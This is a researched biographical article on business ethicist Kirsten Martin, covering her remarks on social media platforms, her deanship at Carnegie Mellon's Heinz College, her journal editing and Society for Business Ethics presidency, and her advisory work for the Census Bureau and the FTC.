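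She was harder on Facebook. When the company renamed itself Meta in October 2021, she said its executives had not proved trustworthy in the real world and asked why anyone should trust them in a virtual one. Days later, the company said it would shut down its facial recognition system. Martin told the Associated Press that the decision was an example of trying to make decisions that are good for both the user and the company, and told CNN that it was a good example of "regulatory pressure". Both can be true, but the second remark weakens the first as evidence for *The Power of And*. If regulators made the system too risky to keep, the company's interests matched its users' only because of that pressure.

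Martin defended content moderation, the practice of removing or restricting users' posts, after Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter in April 2022 and promised more free speech. She told the *Globe and Mail* that moderation doesn't necessarily reduce speech and can increase it. If one abusive account drives ten people off a site, removing it leaves more people talking. The argument depends on moderators choosing the right accounts, and Musk's supporters doubted that Twitter's moderators had done so.

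Musk said in May that he would lift the ban on Donald Trump's account. Martin predicted that more people would object to Trump's return than had objected to the ban, and told CNN that sites without moderation "have not taken off". Musk restored the account in November. Many advertisers stopped spending on the site, which fits her warning about the business, but the site has survived as X.

Her comments on TikTok were more sympathetic than those of many American politicians. In February 2022 she called its data practices fairly standard for social media, and that December she said governments were banning the app because politicians were frustrated that they couldn't crack its influence. But the politicians' main worry was that the Chinese government could make TikTok's owner hand over data. Martin herself argues that who receives information matters as well as how much a company collects,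 so comparing TikTok with other apps doesn't address that worry. She did criticise TikTok in February 2023, after it admitted that employees could promote chosen videos. She said viewers like to think that a popular video has earned its audience, when an employee may simply have pushed a button.

In March 2024 she objected to office booths that measure stress, applying the same view of privacy to employers. The sources consulted contain no statement by her from 2025 or 2026 on generative AI, AI regulation or catastrophic risk.

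### Dean at Carnegie Mellon

James Garrett, the provost of Carnegie Mellon University, announced on 5 June 2025 that Martin would be the next dean of Heinz College, after a global search. She started on 1 July, succeeding Ramayya Krishnan, who had led the college since 2008. Martin praised the college for combining people, policy and technology, which she said "define our era".

That month she also took over from Krishnan at the Block Center for Technology and Society, as its interim faculty director. The software executive Keith Block and his wife, Suzanne Kelley, funded the center's creation in 2019. It studies the economic and social effects of new technology and develops policies to spread the benefits more widely. When Carnegie Mellon University announced the change, Martin said she wanted the center's research and policy work "to ensure technology truly serves society".

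The interim appointment has since ended, although one Carnegie Mellon profile page still gives her the title. The Block Center's *Our People* page lists Michael Luca as director and Martin as an adviser. Luca is an economist who studies the design of online information environments, according to the center's *About Us* page. Neither of the center's pages gives the date of the handover.

As dean, Martin oversees the faculty, research and graduate programs. The *Pittsburgh Business Times* reported in December 2025 that she wanted to make the programs more accessible to working professionals. In her first term, the college opened a campus-based master's degree in AI Systems Management. Heinz College's job advertisement *Director for AI Systems Management Programs* lists the degree alongside an online certificate in the same subject. Krishnan's administration must have planned most of the degree,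 since students normally apply months before a program begins. The certificate is closer to Martin's stated aim, because people with jobs can take it without moving to Pittsburgh.

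## What has she done as an editor, society president and adviser?

Martin did most of this work alongside her professorships. She was a section editor at the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Section editors handle a journal's submissions on one subject. They usually decide first whether a manuscript is worth reviewing. If it is, they choose the reviewers, read their reports, and then reject the article, ask for changes or accept it, sometimes subject to an editor-in-chief's approval.

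The choice of reviewers can determine what an article ends up being about. Suppose someone submits a study of shops that use facial recognition to catch shoplifters. A marketing scholar might ask whether honest customers keep coming back, while a computer scientist might ask whether the software misidentifies some people more often than others. An editor who has never thought about the second question may not invite anyone who would ask it.

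### Two titles at one journal

Martin was the journal's research and business ethics editor in 2018, according to the Society for Business Ethics, and probably became its technology and business ethics editor in 2020 or soon after. InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles people and groups in American politics, took the older title from her own site in May 2020, though her site may already have been out of date. An undated Notre Dame biography, which mentions her spring 2020 book and nothing later, gives the newer title. She certainly held it by the journal's 40th anniversary, since *Technology, Megatrends and Work* (2022), a collection of commentaries by the journal's editors, names her as editor of a section dedicated to technology.

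It is less clear when she stopped being technology editor. Carnegie Mellon University wrote in June 2025 that she "served as" technology editor, but her later profile there says she still is. The June notice is more likely to be right. It used "currently" for another of her posts, so the past tense looks deliberate, and the profile repeats wording from her older biographies.

Freeman, her longtime co-author, was co-editor-in-chief with Michelle Greenwood for part of this period. He had started by 2017, when they signed an editorial on their plans for the journal. EconPapers' catalog of the *Journal of Business Ethics* still lists both. He had probably left by 2025, because he did not sign that year's announcement of a new editor-in-chief (Greenwood, Islam and Nijssen, 2025).

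### The 2019 symposium

In 2008 Martin had complained that business ethicists paid too little attention to technology. In 2019 she, Katie Shilton of the University of Maryland and Jeffery Smith of Seattle University introduced a symposium of five articles in the *Journal of Business Ethics*. Martin, Shilton and Smith (2019), in *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*, observed that engineers, lawyers, computer scientists and sociologists had all studied the ethics of technology, but had in turn said less about the firms and managers who design and sell it.

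Martin and her co-authors gave two reasons why firms should take responsibility. First, nobody else was doing so, since no agency yet examined how companies designed and applied new digital technologies. Second, designers make moral choices, a familiar point of Martin's. They applied to engineers the philosopher Richard Rudner's 1953 argument that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science, and make them badly if they pretend otherwise.

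The symposium's editors therefore asked managers to examine the data behind automated decisions, to consider whether the people affected can understand the results, and to watch how the profit motive affects both. A company that makes money by predicting what users will buy has a reason to worry less about their privacy. The editors were also skeptical of warnings that regulation would destroy the online content industry, which they compared to steel companies' statements about environmental rules in the 1970s. But they reminded scholars of technology that private markets also pay for useful inventions.

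Two of the articles concerned employees. Ulrich Leicht-Deobald and his colleagues argued that software for hiring and monitoring can damage personal integrity, which they defined as consistency between a person's convictions, words and actions. For example, a supervisor might believe that a good worker had a bad month because her child was ill, but give her a low rating because the program did. The researchers suggested involving employees in designing such tools. Aurélie Leclercq-Vandelannoitte studied an international car company that took social responsibility seriously but treated the strain of constant connection as a problem for particular employees. She called the company's unawareness a purposeful abdication of responsibility.

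Tae Wan Kim and Alan Scheller-Wolf asked what companies owe people who lose their jobs to automation. They thought neither shareholder theory nor stakeholder theory could answer this, because a displaced worker is no longer an employee and may not belong to the firm's community in the usual sense. But Freeman's definition of a stakeholder is wider than that, and surely includes a worker the firm has replaced with a machine. Their point is stronger for a young person who never finds a first job, since no single company caused that. They proposed that companies host "university-like" communities where people without work could deliberate about business and the common good. Martin and colleagues found the idea idealistic at times. A company that automates to save on wages would need a reason to spend the savings on such communities.

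Martin had applied integrative social contracts theory to privacy, and Livia Levine applied it to online communities, whose members often can't identify or punish a cheat. Levine argued that norms of trust and cooperation still bind those members. Martin and her co-authors suggested that researchers next examine what platforms owe the communities they host.

The remaining article, by Richard Owen and Keren Naa Abeka Arthur, complicates the introduction's view of regulation. They studied a financial services firm that asked customers for consent and developed new products from anonymized data. National privacy law didn't directly cover these innovations, but the firm was used to complying with it and applied the same habits to them. If this one firm is typical, companies restrain themselves partly because a regulator has already restrained them elsewhere. The introduction also somewhat overstated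 the lack of oversight. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation had applied since May 2018, and national authorities could investigate how companies used personal data.

Springer later reprinted the symposium as a book. According to the bookseller Deutsche Buchhandlung's page for *Business and the Ethical Implications of Technology*, the book also contains an article on female chief executives and the quality of company earnings, which has no obvious connection to the theme.

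### President of the Society for Business Ethics

Martin had attended the society's annual meetings since she was a doctoral student, and gave her first academic presentations there. Members elected her to its board in 2018, and she took office that August. The term was five years, according to her Notre Dame profile. She was program chair for the 2021 annual meeting and then president for 2021–22, which was also her first year as director of ND-TEC.

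She used her presidential address in August 2022 to criticise the field. In the published version, *Who Counts in Business Ethics* (Martin, 2023), she complained that business ethics journals had printed nothing about the harms of online platforms between 2013 and 2019. In the same years, 46 US states passed laws against posting intimate pictures of people without their consent.

That offense shows what she thought the field was missing. One person uploads a picture, another looks at it, and the website earns money from advertising. All three may be satisfied, but the woman in the picture is not a party to the transaction. She is a stakeholder by Freeman's definition, but unlike a customer or an employee, she has nothing to withdraw from the website. Martin called people in this position marginalized stakeholders.

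Her explanation for the neglect came from standpoint theory, which holds that what researchers recognise as a problem depends on their own position and experience. If most business ethicists are men, they may be slow to notice harms that fall mainly on women. To see who was writing, Martin recorded the gender of every author in *Business Ethics Quarterly*, the society's journal, since its first issue in 1991. Men made up 78 percent of the authors. By article, the authorship was as follows:

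- one man: 51 percent
- several men: 22 percent
- one or more women, with no men: 12 percent
- men and women together: 15 percent

Martin says that over 70 percent of the articles "currently being published" have only male authors, but her 73 percent figure covers the journal's whole history. Since she also found that mixed-gender teams had become more common, the recent share is probably lower.

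Her most useful finding was that special issues, in which guest editors who know a topic choose the articles, included more women overall than regular issues. One special issue in 2011 had eight female authors and three male, when the usual ratio was the reverse, though two in 2012 had no women. Martin concluded that editors matter, and that women were writing on business ethics but either weren't submitting to the regular issues or weren't being accepted.

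Those two possibilities call for different remedies, and a count of published articles can't distinguish between them. It also can't show that more female authors would have led to earlier work on platforms, because Martin counted who wrote the articles, not what they were about. She had been a section editor at the field's other main journal for at least the last part of the period in which nothing appeared. Editors can only accept articles that people write, which fits her view that the field needed different authors, but also fits the simpler explanation that few business ethicists knew much about software.

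She didn't want to leave the subject to other disciplines. She said that scholars in law and computer science tend to assume that business is bad, while management researchers too easily believe that a new technology is efficient and accurate. She recommended Bhargava and Assadi's argument about using AI to interview job applicants. They argue that an employer gives up something valuable when it lets a program choose its staff, even if the program always chooses well.

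Martin also joined the program committee of the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, the largest privacy law conference in the United States, and was still on it in June 2025. Program committees choose which papers a conference discusses, so this was also editorial work, but with lawyers rather than business ethicists.

### The Census Bureau

On 12 October 2012, the Census Bureau (2012) named Martin to its new National Advisory Committee on Racial, Ethnic and Other Populations. The 32-member committee advised the bureau on the cost and accuracy of its surveys and on privacy. The announcement also identifies the consulting firm from her early career as Andersen Consulting, confirms that the telecommunications company was Sprint, and lists her as an assistant professor at George Washington University.

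The bureau had a privacy problem in Martin's field. When a household doesn't return its census form, a worker has to visit, often several times. To save money on the 2020 census, the bureau considered filling gaps with records from other agencies and data bought from companies. On Martin's view of privacy, a woman who gave her address to a benefits office might reasonably object if a different agency used it, even for a good purpose.

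A working group of the committee examined another difficulty. The National Advisory Committee on Racial, Ethnic, and Other Populations' *Final Report* (2016) found that the records were hardest to match for many of the people the census already tended to miss, including children, homeless people and undocumented immigrants. Many of these groups also had less internet access, so moving the census online wouldn't necessarily help. The full committee approved the group's recommendations in May 2016 after a few revisions. Martin was not in the working group, so at most she voted and commented on its work.

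She was still on the committee in 2018 but had probably left before it ended, as her later biographies don't mention the seat. The Census Project's *Trump Administration Officially Disbands Census Advisory Committees* (2025) reports that the Commerce Department terminated the committee in June 2025, along with the bureau's other advisory committees, under an executive order to shrink the federal bureaucracy.

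### Voice cloning and other briefings

According to her Carnegie Mellon profile, Martin has given testimony or briefings to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, and to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The profile also lists the Treasury, the Justice Department and a German ministry, but gives no dates or subjects. "Briefings" could mean anything from formal evidence to a workshop talk. For example, a copy of her events list includes a National Academy of Engineering workshop in May 2021 on using AI to recruit and admit students.

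She has also sat on the advisory board of the Future of Privacy Forum since at least 2018. The forum is a Washington think tank whose supporters include technology companies, so her seat raises a milder version of the question about IBM's place at Notre Dame.

On 28 January 2020 the FTC held a workshop on voice cloning, which imitates a real person's speech. The agency said in its announcement that the technology could give people who had lost their speech a version of their own voice, but could also help scammers impersonate others. The workshop's agenda, FTC's *You Don't Say* (2020), lists Martin on an ethics panel with speakers from Microsoft, MIT and the National Academy of Engineering.

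The agenda lists the speakers but not their arguments, though her 2018 account of responsibility for algorithms applies readily to voice cloning. A company that sells a voice-cloning program decides whether to require proof that the person whose voice is copied agreed. On her account, the company therefore shares responsibility if a customer uses the program to imitate someone's grandson and ask for money.

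The FTC eventually acted, mostly by encouraging others to invent solutions. In April 2024 it announced four winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge. The FTC's *Approaches to Address AI-enabled Voice Cloning* (2024) explains that entrants could propose ways to prevent misuse, detect a cloned voice during a call, or check a recording afterwards. The challenge came four years after a workshop with at least eight speakers, so there is little reason to credit Martin with it.

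It also did not settle how much the makers of such programs should have to do. Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down* puts Americans' losses to imposter scams at nearly $3 billion in 2024. The organisation asked the FTC to investigate companies that facilitate voice-cloning scams and to resume work on a rule against impersonating individuals.
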